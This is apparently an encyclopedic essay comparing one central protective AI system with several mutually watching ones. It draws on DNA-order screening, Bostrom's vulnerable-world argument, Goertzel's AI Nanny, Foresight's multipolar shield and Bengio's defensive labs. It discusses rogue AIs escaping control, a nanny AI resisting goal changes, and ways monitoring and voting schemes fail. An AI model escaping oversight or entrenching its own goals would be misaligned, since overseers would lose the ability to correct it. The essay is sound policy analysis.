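# Protecting society with one central AI system or with several competing ones

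## Protective AI systems and the two ways to arrange them

A protective AI system is meant to detect, prevent or stop serious threats to a society. The threats most often considered are AI-run cyberattacks, engineered pathogens, and AI systems that have escaped their owners' control. Some of these could unfold faster than any human team could respond, and others might leave traces too faint for anyone to find by hand. A society can put one central system in charge of this work, or it can rely on several separately controlled systems that share the work and monitor one another.

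### Screening orders for DNA

The trade in synthetic DNA is already a small example of defenders trying to keep up with AI. Biologists order DNA sequences online from companies that make and ship the molecules. Customers can assemble the pieces into genes, or into the whole genome of a bacterium or virus, so many suppliers compare incoming orders with sequences they know to be dangerous. AI protein-design tools make that comparison harder because they can rewrite a toxin so that its sequence no longer looks much like the original, while the protein may still do the same damage.

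In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz (2026) tested four screening tools, all recently patched against AI-made designs, on dangerous proteins that AI had rewritten in this way. He also tested them on small pieces of the sequences. Two tools reliably caught fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of the DNA code), and the other two improved after an upgrade. This is a good result for defenders, but it came after patching, and Horvitz concludes that other ways of screening are urgently needed. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function, though this helps only if the designer used a tool that adds the watermark.

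A protective system in any field observes, classifies, decides and then acts. A DNA supplier, for example, observes by receiving a sequence and a customer's name. Software classifies the sequence as harmless or possibly dangerous by comparing it with a database. A person or program then decides what to do by weighing the match against what the supplier knows about the customer, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus. Finally, the supplier acts by shipping the order, holding it while staff ask questions, or refusing it. The supplier can leave the decision to its staff because an order can wait a day. A cyberattack may require a faster response, and then the software has to decide as well as classify.

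Each step can fail, and a new American policy gives examples. On 5 November 2026, the US government announced that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). The suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen their orders. This had been voluntary, and the requirement phases in over 340 days. It covers sequences of 50 base pairs or more, but Kevin Esvelt of MIT objected that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them up. That would be a failure of observation, since no supplier would see anything alarming. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins added that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that DNA can be altered without synthesising it. The policy also doesn't cover scientists who work without federal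 money, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to close that gap.

Action can fail too, because one supplier's refusal achieves little if another will ship the order. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030 with this in mind. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while DNA stays cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers. These aims conflict, because a supplier that refuses every doubtful order will stop more attackers but also turn away more legitimate biologists.

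The choice of arrangement could affect whether anyone detects a split order like Esvelt's. One body that saw every supplier's orders might notice that the pieces fit together, while separate suppliers might notice only if they pooled their information.

### Who has the final say

A protective system's operator is the company, agency or other body that controls it. In a centralised arrangement, one protective system, or several under one authority, makes the final decisions about protection. In a multipolar arrangement, several protective systems under separate operators share the work, and none can overrule all the others.

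DNA screening has elements of both arrangements. Many companies do the checking, but in the United States a single agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is now responsible for implementing the new policy, though according to 王 it did not get enough money to do so. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to spread anyway, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them.

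Writers on the subject usually place such arrangements along a line. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay, puts a single superintelligent system under one global authority at one end and a diverse network of AI systems, people and institutions at the other, with a few national AI projects in between. The blogger Beren calls the two ends "AI monotheism" and "AI polytheism" and adds an "oligopoly" of a few competing AIs. However, a single line cannot show that the number of systems, the independence of their designs and the number of bodies that control them can vary separately.

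| Arrangement | A flaw in one design affects | One corrupt operator controls |
|---|---|---|
| One model under one agency | the only system | the only system |
| Five copies of one model under five agencies | all five systems | one system |
| Five different models under one agency | one system | all five systems |
| Five different models under five agencies | one system | one system |

The two middle rows are mixed cases. Suppose five agencies each run a copy of the same model. An attacker who finds a DNA sequence that evades one copy can use it to evade all five. This is a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a flaw, a supplier, a method or training data. The arrangement counts as multipolar because no agency can give orders to the others, but the shared model is a single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure makes the whole arrangement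 fail.

Now suppose one agency runs five models of different designs. The attacker's sequence would have to fool all five, which is harder. But anyone who takes over the agency also takes over all five models. This is called capture, which means that control of a protective system passes to people or interests it was not meant to serve. Capture can happen violently, as in a coup, or quietly, as when an industry comes to steer its own regulator, a risk that Hopkins raises for DNA screening.

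Independence is a matter of degree, although the table presents it as yes or no. Two rival companies may train their models on much of the same data, and their products may then share blind spots that neither company knows about. Control can also be partial. A single system could answer to several bodies if each had to consent before it acted.

Besides capture by people, the other great danger is that the system itself may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its designers or users did not intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguishes the "control problem" of designing AI systems that do what their designers intend from the "political problem" of getting the people whom AI makes powerful to use it for the common good. Separate operators mainly address the political problem and independent designs mainly address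 the control problem, and an arrangement can easily have one without the other.

### One country or the whole world

A country could give one agency the final say over protection at home while every other country made its own arrangements. Protection would then be centralised within that country but still multipolar across the world. Much of the fear of central control concerns a larger arrangement that Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. Such a body could prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

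The definition allows any form of government, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge. A singleton can also be diverse internally. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, where many different people pursue their own aims, and a singleton could presumably run several protective systems of different designs. A world agency that only screened DNA orders would be a central protector but not a singleton, because it would have no authority over taxes or territory and could not put down a challenger.

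The difference in scale matters most when a protector goes wrong. Bostrom points out that if one state turns bad, some of its people can leave, other states can overtake it or intervene, and better-run neighbours offer a model for reform. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so none of these remedies is available. But a national protector has no power over a laboratory abroad, and a pathogen released there would spread across the border.

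### Where the idea came from

The idea predates today's AI systems. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was about nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. Drexler's answer to its dangers was the active shield, a deployed network that detects attacks and responds to them automatically. In the book's missile-defence example, a system in space would sense that a thousand missiles had just taken off, assess this as an attempted first strike, and try to destroy them. (Drexler uses "assess" to cover both classifying and deciding.) Because the system would fire only at massive flights of missiles, nobody could use it to attack or to blockade space, and no general would command it from day to day. In a passage quoted by Butler (2001) in the mailing-list post *Re: Active Shields*, Drexler describes the builders of shields using AI systems to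 multiply the defender's advantages.

Drexler did not expect rival powers to keep each other safe. In the past, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still hold a rough military balance, but with advanced AI or self-copying machines, he warned, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". So he wanted the democracies to keep their lead and build the shields, either alone, while letting other countries inspect the key designs, or jointly with their opponents. He wanted the institutions in charge to have checks and balances and stay open to public scrutiny. This arrangement is more centralised than multipolar, and its restraint comes from the institutions and from shields that could not attack. Much later, Foresight Institute's *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS* recast the active shield as a multipolar system whose parts monitor one another.

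Bostrom's 2006 paper on singletons supplied the term for the worldwide version. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, and named a decisive lead in AI as one way this might happen.

The opposite view got its best-known statement in December 2015, when Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that would give its work away. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes a later account in which the founders discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They decided in favor of many, which would provide checks and balances. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether this would also arm a "Dr. Evil". *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), a blog post, reproduces Altman's reply that most humans are good and together contain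 the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He added that if a single AI were vastly more powerful than anything else, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

Alexander, drawing on Bostrom's earlier work, objected that the reply assumed people could control such systems at all. Careful developers need time to test, and publishing the designs lets the most careless developer in the world build one first. Alexander accepted that the founders' plan made sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to manage, since many systems of similar strength would then probably coexist. If AI went from feeble to superhuman in weeks, there would be no period in which similarly strong systems coexisted.

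Bostrom took up the argument in 2016 and called it "quite problematic". Having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will act in the interests of humans, just as competition among modern humans did little for other hominid species. If the AIs are copies or slight variations of one template, they might all have the same flaw. Open publication makes this more likely because laboratories can borrow each other's code. Bostrom suggested that if having many AIs did help, it might be better for a single developer to build them all, because it could keep them evenly matched, although they would also tend to be more alike. A balance among AIs also might not last, particularly without a state strong enough to enforce the law on them.

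Neither side had experimental evidence, and they were partly answering different questions. Altman's analogy is about bad people who get hold of AI. It has some force there, provided that the good majority can act in time and defending is not much harder than attacking. It is weaker against misaligned AIs because it assumes that most AIs are on our side, which Bostrom doubted. Beren returned to the subject in January 2026 and stated both conditions explicitly, saying that the other AIs can contain a rogue one if enough of them are aligned and attackers do not have a large advantage over defenders.

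## How one central protective system would work

If somebody invents a weapon that is cheap to make and almost impossible to stop, attackers will have the large advantage that Beren's argument assumes they lack, and a well-behaved majority of AIs or people may not be enough to protect society. Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that to survive such an invention, a civilisation would need much stronger policing and much stronger global governance than the world has now.

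### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a large urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history he calls "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have tried to keep this secret. But to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, he would have had to tell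 them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had closed the physics departments, some students would have guessed the reason, and if it had confiscated glass and batteries, some people would have hidden theirs. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but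 he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

The default condition has three features, and the world has all of them today:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people and step in reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
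- **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve their coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types. Easy nukes are a Type-1 vulnerability, where destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will sooner or later carry it out. The more damage each attack does, the less easy it has to be. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but if the same five could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization.

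In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong reasons to use destructive power they already have. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which each side could track the other's missile submarines, so whoever struck first would escape retaliation. In Type 2b, many people each do a little damage. An example would be a world in which burning fuel was going to warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. Type 0 is an accident that would happen even to careful, well-coordinated people. Scientists made this kind of mistake with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. They calculated a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing.

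There are four conceivable ways to prevent devastation, and Bostrom thinks two of them hold little promise. Stopping technology would mean ending almost all invention everywhere, which he considers a catastrophe in itself, although he favours slowing particularly dangerous research. Changing people's motives would achieve less than one might hope. Nobody knows in advance how deadly a new weapon will be, and Bostrom treats it as roughly equally likely that one person could use it to kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, a range of nearly four powers of ten. Halving the number of would-be attackers would halve the deaths from any given weapon, a shift of only 0.3 of a power of ten. On these assumptions, halving their number would prevent devastation in about 0.3/3.9, or 8%, of cases, which fits Bostrom's own estimate of 5 or 10%.

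That leaves the other two features of the default condition, policing and governance.

### Watching every person and restraining every state

Preventive policing at this level means catching anyone who starts to prepare an act of mass destruction, including people whom no punishment would deter. Bostrom's example is the "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device that everybody wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors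 of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them. Both AI and people monitor the officers.

AI observes and classifies, and a person decides, much as happens at a DNA supplier. Bostrom also mentions a version in which 100 randomly chosen citizens watch the anonymised footage, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look.

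Bostrom calculates that tags for the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to around US$140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. The $140 is an assumption about the future prices of cameras, storage and computing, and nobody has costed a real system on this basis. Bostrom adds that the tags might save money overall because they would prevent so much ordinary crime.

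The system would have to be ready before anyone knew which threat it would need to stop. A laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody could use it to kill millions, which would leave hours or days to respond. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. One safeguard would be what he calls structured transparency, where several independent parties must each approve the system's operation and each official sees only what the task requires. He leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this, and he notes that even a well-run system might lead others to build similar ones without the safeguards. He deliberately says little about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, and does not judge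 whether the protection would be worth them.

Policing individuals does not stop a government from starting a war. Bostrom thinks that better control at home could even make wars between states more likely, because the bloodiest wars so far have depended on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. The system therefore needs the second capacity, global governance strong enough to make states keep an agreement when they have powerful reasons to break it. In the submarine example, a body with that strength could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check.

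### The AI Nanny

People still govern in Bostrom's scheme, but the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed that an AI should govern, at least for a while. He set out the design in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) and followed it with a journal article, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world. Goertzel wanted to delay it until people understood how to make it go well.

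The AI Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would be connected to online and physical surveillance systems across the world, and it would control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation in people's homes. Its programmed goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals.

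Goertzel includes the Nanny's limits in the same list of goals. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggested it had misunderstood its instructions. Within 200 years it would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI, not to human governments. Goertzel calls the 200 years "somewhat arbitrary" and says people could launch the Nanny again if they still weren't ready. The abstract of the 2012 article also allows for a Nanny that holds off the singularity forever.

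Nobody outside the Nanny would enforce these limits. The Nanny itself would judge what a majority would oppose and whether a critic had a point. Goertzel concedes that nobody can specify its goals precisely and that this problem has no perfect solution. He offers no answer beyond "Oops" to the possibility that someone notices a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake.

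The proposal depends heavily on Goertzel's premise that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a safe superintelligence. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, suggesting that programming a safe Nanny means solving most or all of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel has a fair point that his system would not need to keep its goals intact while rewriting itself into something vastly more intelligent. But its builders would still need to give it the right goals at the start, because it would control the whole world, and his design does little to make that easier. *Narrow AI Nanny*, a later proposal, drops the superintelligence because it would be hard to control, and relies instead on a global surveillance state powered by narrow AI, meaning AI built for particular tasks. The AI itself would then be somewhat less dangerous,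 but more of the danger would come from whoever runs the state.

### The coordination case

A single protector with authority everywhere would leave no country's laboratories unwatched. The advantage is clearest with the pathogen that kills billions after one release. If 190 countries watch their laboratories and one does not, an attacker can go to that one. Bostrom compares such a country, which might have refused because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The country could be well governed in every other way and still expose everyone else to the danger.

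A single protector would also have no rival to race against. When there are several powers and one is about to deploy a working shield, its competitors may fear that they will soon be defenceless and attack first, even though none of them wanted a war. Foresight Institute, which prefers many shields that watch one another, admits it has no simple answer to this problem. However, a central system avoids the problem only once it is in place. Before then the incentive to attack may be even stronger, since states that expect a world government to take them over have more to lose by waiting. Goertzel says that setting up the Nanny would take either closer cooperation among the most powerful governments than exists now, or one party that installs it without asking anybody else. The second route would give rivals this same reason to attack.

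One system could also respond to a threat without first negotiating with anyone. It could connect the pieces of Esvelt's split DNA order, close the affected laboratories and warn hospitals. If separate operators could each take drastic action alone instead, adding more of them would make it more likely that at least one would misjudge the evidence and do something unwise. Bostrom and two co-authors named this the "unilateralist's curse".

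A central AI might also coordinate better than a central bureaucracy. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, draws on an argument from Bostrom's earlier work. As a human organisation grows, more of its members divert its resources to their own ends and messages take longer to get through. The parts of one AI could share a single goal, so they would have no reason to work against one another. This assumes that the designers succeed. If they give the system the wrong goal, all its parts will pursue that goal instead.

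### Does it have to be one system?

Very little of the argument so far requires a single AI. Bostrom gives the policing to states, and nearly 200 states could together cover the whole world while each ran its own tags, software and monitoring stations. His argument does require an authority that can force unwilling states to take part and stop states from attacking each other. He would accept powerful multilateral institutions, or a single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency. His argument allows this authority to be limited to the few problems that might devastate civilisation. It would have the final say on those, so the arrangement would be centralised even if every country used different software. However, a body strong enough to overrule a nuclear power might not stay within its remit.

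Several competing systems could in principle do the same job, because the other operators together may be able to overrule any one operator. But they might not do so reliably or in time.

| Danger | What would have to be in place | Could separate operators provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can build a devastating weapon | Very reliable policing in every country | Yes, if every country takes part |
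| Striking first pays | Some power that can restrain any state | Only if the rest always unite against an attacker |
| Many small harms add up | Rules that every country enforces | Yes, if the rest can stop free-riders |
| A new technology hides a fatal flaw | Someone who notices before anyone uses it | Possibly, and central authority alone would not help |

History gives some reason to doubt the second row. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, but decades of effort led to only limited disarmament. Bostrom counts the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a success, but it did not require anyone to give up a decisive weapon. Talks can also take decades, while a published recipe for a pathogen might leave only a few days to respond. States could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance what will happen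 to a member that lets its protections lapse, but they would still have to trust one another to carry out the agreement.

Partial measures need less agreement. Bostrom suggests that society could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. That would centralise only one dangerous step, but it would do nothing about weapons that don't need synthetic DNA.

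### When the only government fails

In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that a world government would turn a local collapse into a global one. He first imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who will die in any month when it turns suicidal. To live to 83, this person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. Having a divided mind helps, because most of a person's mind rarely wants to die at the same time. Governments have moods too, and by "suicide" Hanson means any self-destruction, whether deliberate or caused by broken thinking. When one of many powers destroys itself, others take over its place and resources, but nobody would be left to do that if the only power destroyed itself.

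The cumulative risk of ruin grows with time. If the chance of ruin is *p* each year, independently of other years, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.1%. A world government would then have an 82% chance of lasting 200 years, the planned life of the AI Nanny, but only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000. Hanson considers much longer periods. A universal government whose mood changed every second would need around 10²⁰ safe moods in a row to last a trillion years.

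The formula assumes that the risk never falls, but a good constitution might reduce it. A reader commented on Hanson's post that a new mood has to last about four years before it can win a majority in the US Congress. Internal checks have also worked in emergencies, as when the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov vetoed his submarine captain's decision to launch nuclear weapons during the Cuban Missile Crisis. If the 0.1% risk halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 82%. A world government might achieve that reduction, but it would have no second chance if it failed.

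Hanson's argument also works only if the other powers survive one power's suicide. He says that some powers may be large enough to destroy civilisation along with themselves. If ten governments each had a 0.1% chance of doing so every year, the combined risk would be about 1% a year, ten times the risk from a single government. Having fewer such governments would then be safer.

Checks against sudden moods would not help much against a government that was steady and capable but wrong. In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson says he had missed this possibility and now finds it the most worrying. The AI Nanny would be especially prone to this failure because Goertzel gives it a strong inhibition against changing its goals.

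In *Gaming the Future*, Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann take up Hanson's warning about a single point of failure. In the chapter on physical defence, published by Foresight Institute, they point out that a world government would also consist of individuals, some malicious or open to extortion, and that its power would magnify the effects of those individuals' actions. They also expect central power to attract people who want to seize it. In an updated version of the book, Duettmann (2024) again warns against centralising the capacity for violence without checks and balances.

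A world protector's mistakes can be harder to expose than a national protector's. If a national protector wrongly bans a useful vaccine, other countries can go on making it and expose the mistake. Under a world protector, no country could do this. The best reply is that some errors reach everyone no matter who makes them. If one national protector misses a pathogen that can kill billions, people in every other country are in danger too.

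The case for central control is therefore strongest if weapons of that kind are coming, and Hanson is not convinced that they are. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his reply to Bostrom, he says that it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely disasters that call for less. He also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 2,000 years ago. Goertzel assumed the opposite, that technology lets people do more and more damage with fewer resources. Even if Kelly was right about the past, Bostrom's hypothesis is about technologies that have not been invented yet, and one easily made pathogen would be enough to end the pattern.

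## How several mutually watching systems would work

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann share Bostrom's fear that small groups will one day be able to kill billions of people. They accept that preventing this may take surveillance and robotic policing on a scale that should appal everyone, and they urge people to resist both for as long as possible. If resistance fails, they want a multipolar active shield, whose members would watch one another as closely as they watch everyone else.

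### The parts of the shield

The shield needs sensors, but some threats are hard for them to detect. Nuclear weapons are fairly easy to watch for, because almost nobody has a private reason to trade in uranium or do anything that looks like a nuclear test. A dangerous virus is harder, because it could come from a small laboratory with ordinary equipment, and only a sensor that examined the work at the scale of molecules could tell it from a vaccine. Foresight Institute warns that with such monitoring, even homes might not stay private. In its design, the sensors encrypt what they record and disclose it only when a condition the members agreed on beforehand, called a tripwire, is met. The researcher Ben Garfinkel compares this to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives but reveals nothing else about what is in the bag.

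Somebody has to decide what the tripwires are. Experts will disagree about how dangerous some of the technologies in Bostrom's urn are, and some may become more dangerous only after people have used them for years. The preferred approach is to have many people look for such changes, rather than one expert body. One favored model is the writer Robert Reid's idea of a worldwide network of scientists who publish "weather maps" of dangerous pathogens in their own areas. Some technologies can also be assessed before they exist. For example, engineers will probably be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before anyone can build it, which would leave time to agree on tripwires.

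Members would publish the software that decides what counts as an attack and how the shield responds, test it together, and switch it on at the same moment. The proposal compares this to a blockchain such as Ethereum, where many computers run the same rules and check one another's results, so the system doesn't depend on any one participant being honest. The comparison is limited because a computer on a blockchain can reject a false entry by ignoring it, but members can't stop an armed drone that way. Sharing one set of rules also brings back the danger of common-cause failure. If the published rules leave out a pathogen, every member's system will miss it.

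Software cannot seize a test tube, so the shield also needs robots or drones that act when a tripwire fires. Under the proposal, these machines would carry recorders, like police body cameras. If one member uses its machines unlawfully, the others combine theirs to stop it. Members are meant to be "mutually suspicious" so that the shield still works if any one of them is corrupt.

The systems would need a reason to keep each other in check. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter on AI from the same book, argues that a member that is small compared with the rest has an interest in defending the common rules, because it depends on them to get what it wants from the others. The chapter's model is the United States Constitution, which gives officials limited powers and sets institutions against each other, even though this makes government slower. Delay could do more harm in a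 protective system, since an outbreak can spread while the members debate.

### One case from alarm to response

Suppose five countries run a shield together. Each country has its own sensors in every laboratory in all five, and the rules require three matching reports before the system discloses anything. Then somebody in one of them starts assembling a virus on the list.

Four members' sensors match the sequence, and the fifth member's sensor is broken. Four reports are enough, so the software decrypts only the machine's location and the sequence it is making. Under the published rules, the host country's machines have ten minutes to cut the power and lock the building. If they do nothing, the other members' machines may do it. Inspectors from several countries then collect the samples and compare them with the sensor records.

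A month later, the fifth country sends its machines into a rival's vaccine laboratory and announces that it has found a pathogen there. The other four look for the reports that should have come before the raid and find only one, from the fifth country itself, so the raid was unlawful whatever the laboratory was making. They order the machines to leave and block them from shared networks. If that fails, they send their own machines to disable the intruding ones. They target only the part of the network that broke the rules, so the fifth country's sensors elsewhere can keep running.

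The response works only if enough members join it. If all five are equally strong, each has 20% of the total force, so the raider would face 80% if all the others joined and 40% if two of them did not. If the raider has 45% and the other four share the remaining 55% equally, then without just one of them the rest have about 41%, which is less than the raider has. These figures assume that a unit of force is equally useful in attack and defence, which may be wrong.

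The closest precedent Foresight Institute offers is the mutual defence pact, in which several countries promise to act against whoever misbehaves. It also cites the balance of power that lasted for centuries after the Peace of Westphalia but eventually collapsed.

### When the sensors are wrong

This example depends on accurate sensors, because software can confirm that three sensors reported a virus but not that the virus was there. Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem. An automatic contract relies on facts about the outside world, and its users have to trust whoever or whatever supplies them.

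Voting among sensors helps if their errors are independent. Suppose each sensor wrongly reports a virus in one laboratory out of 100. Requiring reports from three of five sensors reduces false alarms to about one laboratory in 100,000. But if all five members buy the same sensor, a harmless sequence that triggers a false alarm in one will trigger it in all of them, and the rate goes back to one in 100.

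Voting is less useful against members that lie. If an alarm needs *k* reports from *n* members, *k* dishonest members can cause a false alarm, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block a real one by staying silent. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, so increasing *k* makes false alarms harder to cause but real ones easier to block.

| Reports needed, out of five | Liars needed to fake an alarm | Liars needed to hide a real one |
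|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A low threshold for acting makes sense when a pathogen could kill billions and the response is mild, such as locking a building for a day, but a high one makes more sense for using force against another system in the group.

Accurate sensors can mislead people too. If an attacker plants a virus in a rival's laboratory, all five sensors will detect it. The shield would correctly lock the building, but the members might well blame the wrong country.

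People have sometimes caught false alarms. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and the officer Stanislav Petrov did not believe it. With a fully automatic shield, nobody would be there to make that judgment. The members could require a person to confirm each alarm, but they would lose some of the speed that made automation attractive.

Foresight Institute mentions Augur, a prediction market that pays its users in reputation tokens for correctly reporting how events turned out. It worked even for disputed bets on the 2020 American election. However, the winner of that election was public knowledge, and very few people could check what was in a locked laboratory. Foresight Institute says the oracle problem becomes pressing only after people have solved all the others. This seems to underestimate its urgency, because an automatic shield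 could raid an innocent laboratory on its first day.

### What its designers cannot solve

Mutual watching works best against misconduct that others can see. If a member attacks somebody, the rest will notice, but if it secretly reads or sells the sensor data, there may be no visible sign. Only inspecting the system's internal workings would reveal the leak, and a system designed to conceal what it observes is hard to inspect. The authors hope that advances in cryptography will help, but admit that this will be the hard part of the design.

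The authors also don't know how to bring about a balanced shield, which would require the United States and China to give up a good deal of military power. Any country able to build a shield with strict limits could also build one without them, and the authors note that the US National Security Agency dropped a surveillance prototype with privacy controls in favour of a more intrusive system. Besides the danger of a first strike, they admit to a "great fear" that the shield would itself amount to a permanent military takeover.

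Proponents argue that such a system is still worth trying because pervasive surveillance and robotic enforcement are coming regardless, and a system with internal checks is better than one without. This is reasonable if the premise is true. The argument is much weaker for a country that could still refuse such surveillance, because building the system would create the machinery that proponents want people to resist.

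### Bengio's defensive laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued that regulation will probably not stop every dangerous AI, because some countries will have weak rules, some companies will neglect safety under competitive pressure, and criminals will ignore the law. As a "Plan B", he proposed that a network of independent non-profit laboratories in a group of democracies develop safe AI systems to defend people against rogue ones. Governments would provide most of the money, and the laboratories' rules would forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance.

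Bengio had several reasons for spreading the work across countries. Computer viruses and pathogens cross borders, so defending against them may require several governments to act. Research also tends to go faster when groups try different approaches and learn from each other. But his main concern was a failure in one place. If a single democracy had the most advanced AI and then stopped being democratic, the whole world would be in danger. If other countries had laboratories of similar ability, they could still restrain it. And if one laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, that AI would face several good ones at least as capable.

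This protection depends on laboratories sharing their major discoveries. A laboratory that kept one to itself might get so far ahead that the others could not contain its mistakes. Bengio expected companies to do this, because sharing a discovery helps their competitors. He also thought commercial pressure would favour less safe products. For example, an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has fewer uses that customers will pay for.

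The laboratories, however, would keep much of their research secret, because a rogue AI could read everything on the internet and attackers could study published defences to find ways round them. Bengio also assumed that whoever built a rogue AI would start from the best published methods, so the defenders would need better, unpublished ones. He did want the laboratories to release safe and useful by-products, such as advances in medicine.

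The laboratories would find it hard to share their methods with each other while keeping them secret from everyone else. If each laboratory has an independent 2% chance of leaking its methods in a given year, ten laboratories have about an 18% chance of at least one leak. Sharing also makes the laboratories more alike. If they all adopt the same method for making AI safe and it has a hidden flaw, they could produce several rogue AIs at once, which was Bostrom's objection to OpenAI's original plan. Bengio wanted the laboratories to use different approaches, which would reduce this risk, but a laboratory that finds a better method will naturally pass it on. Bengio also did not claim to know how to build the defensive systems, and wrote that nobody yet knew how to guarantee that an AI would be safe.

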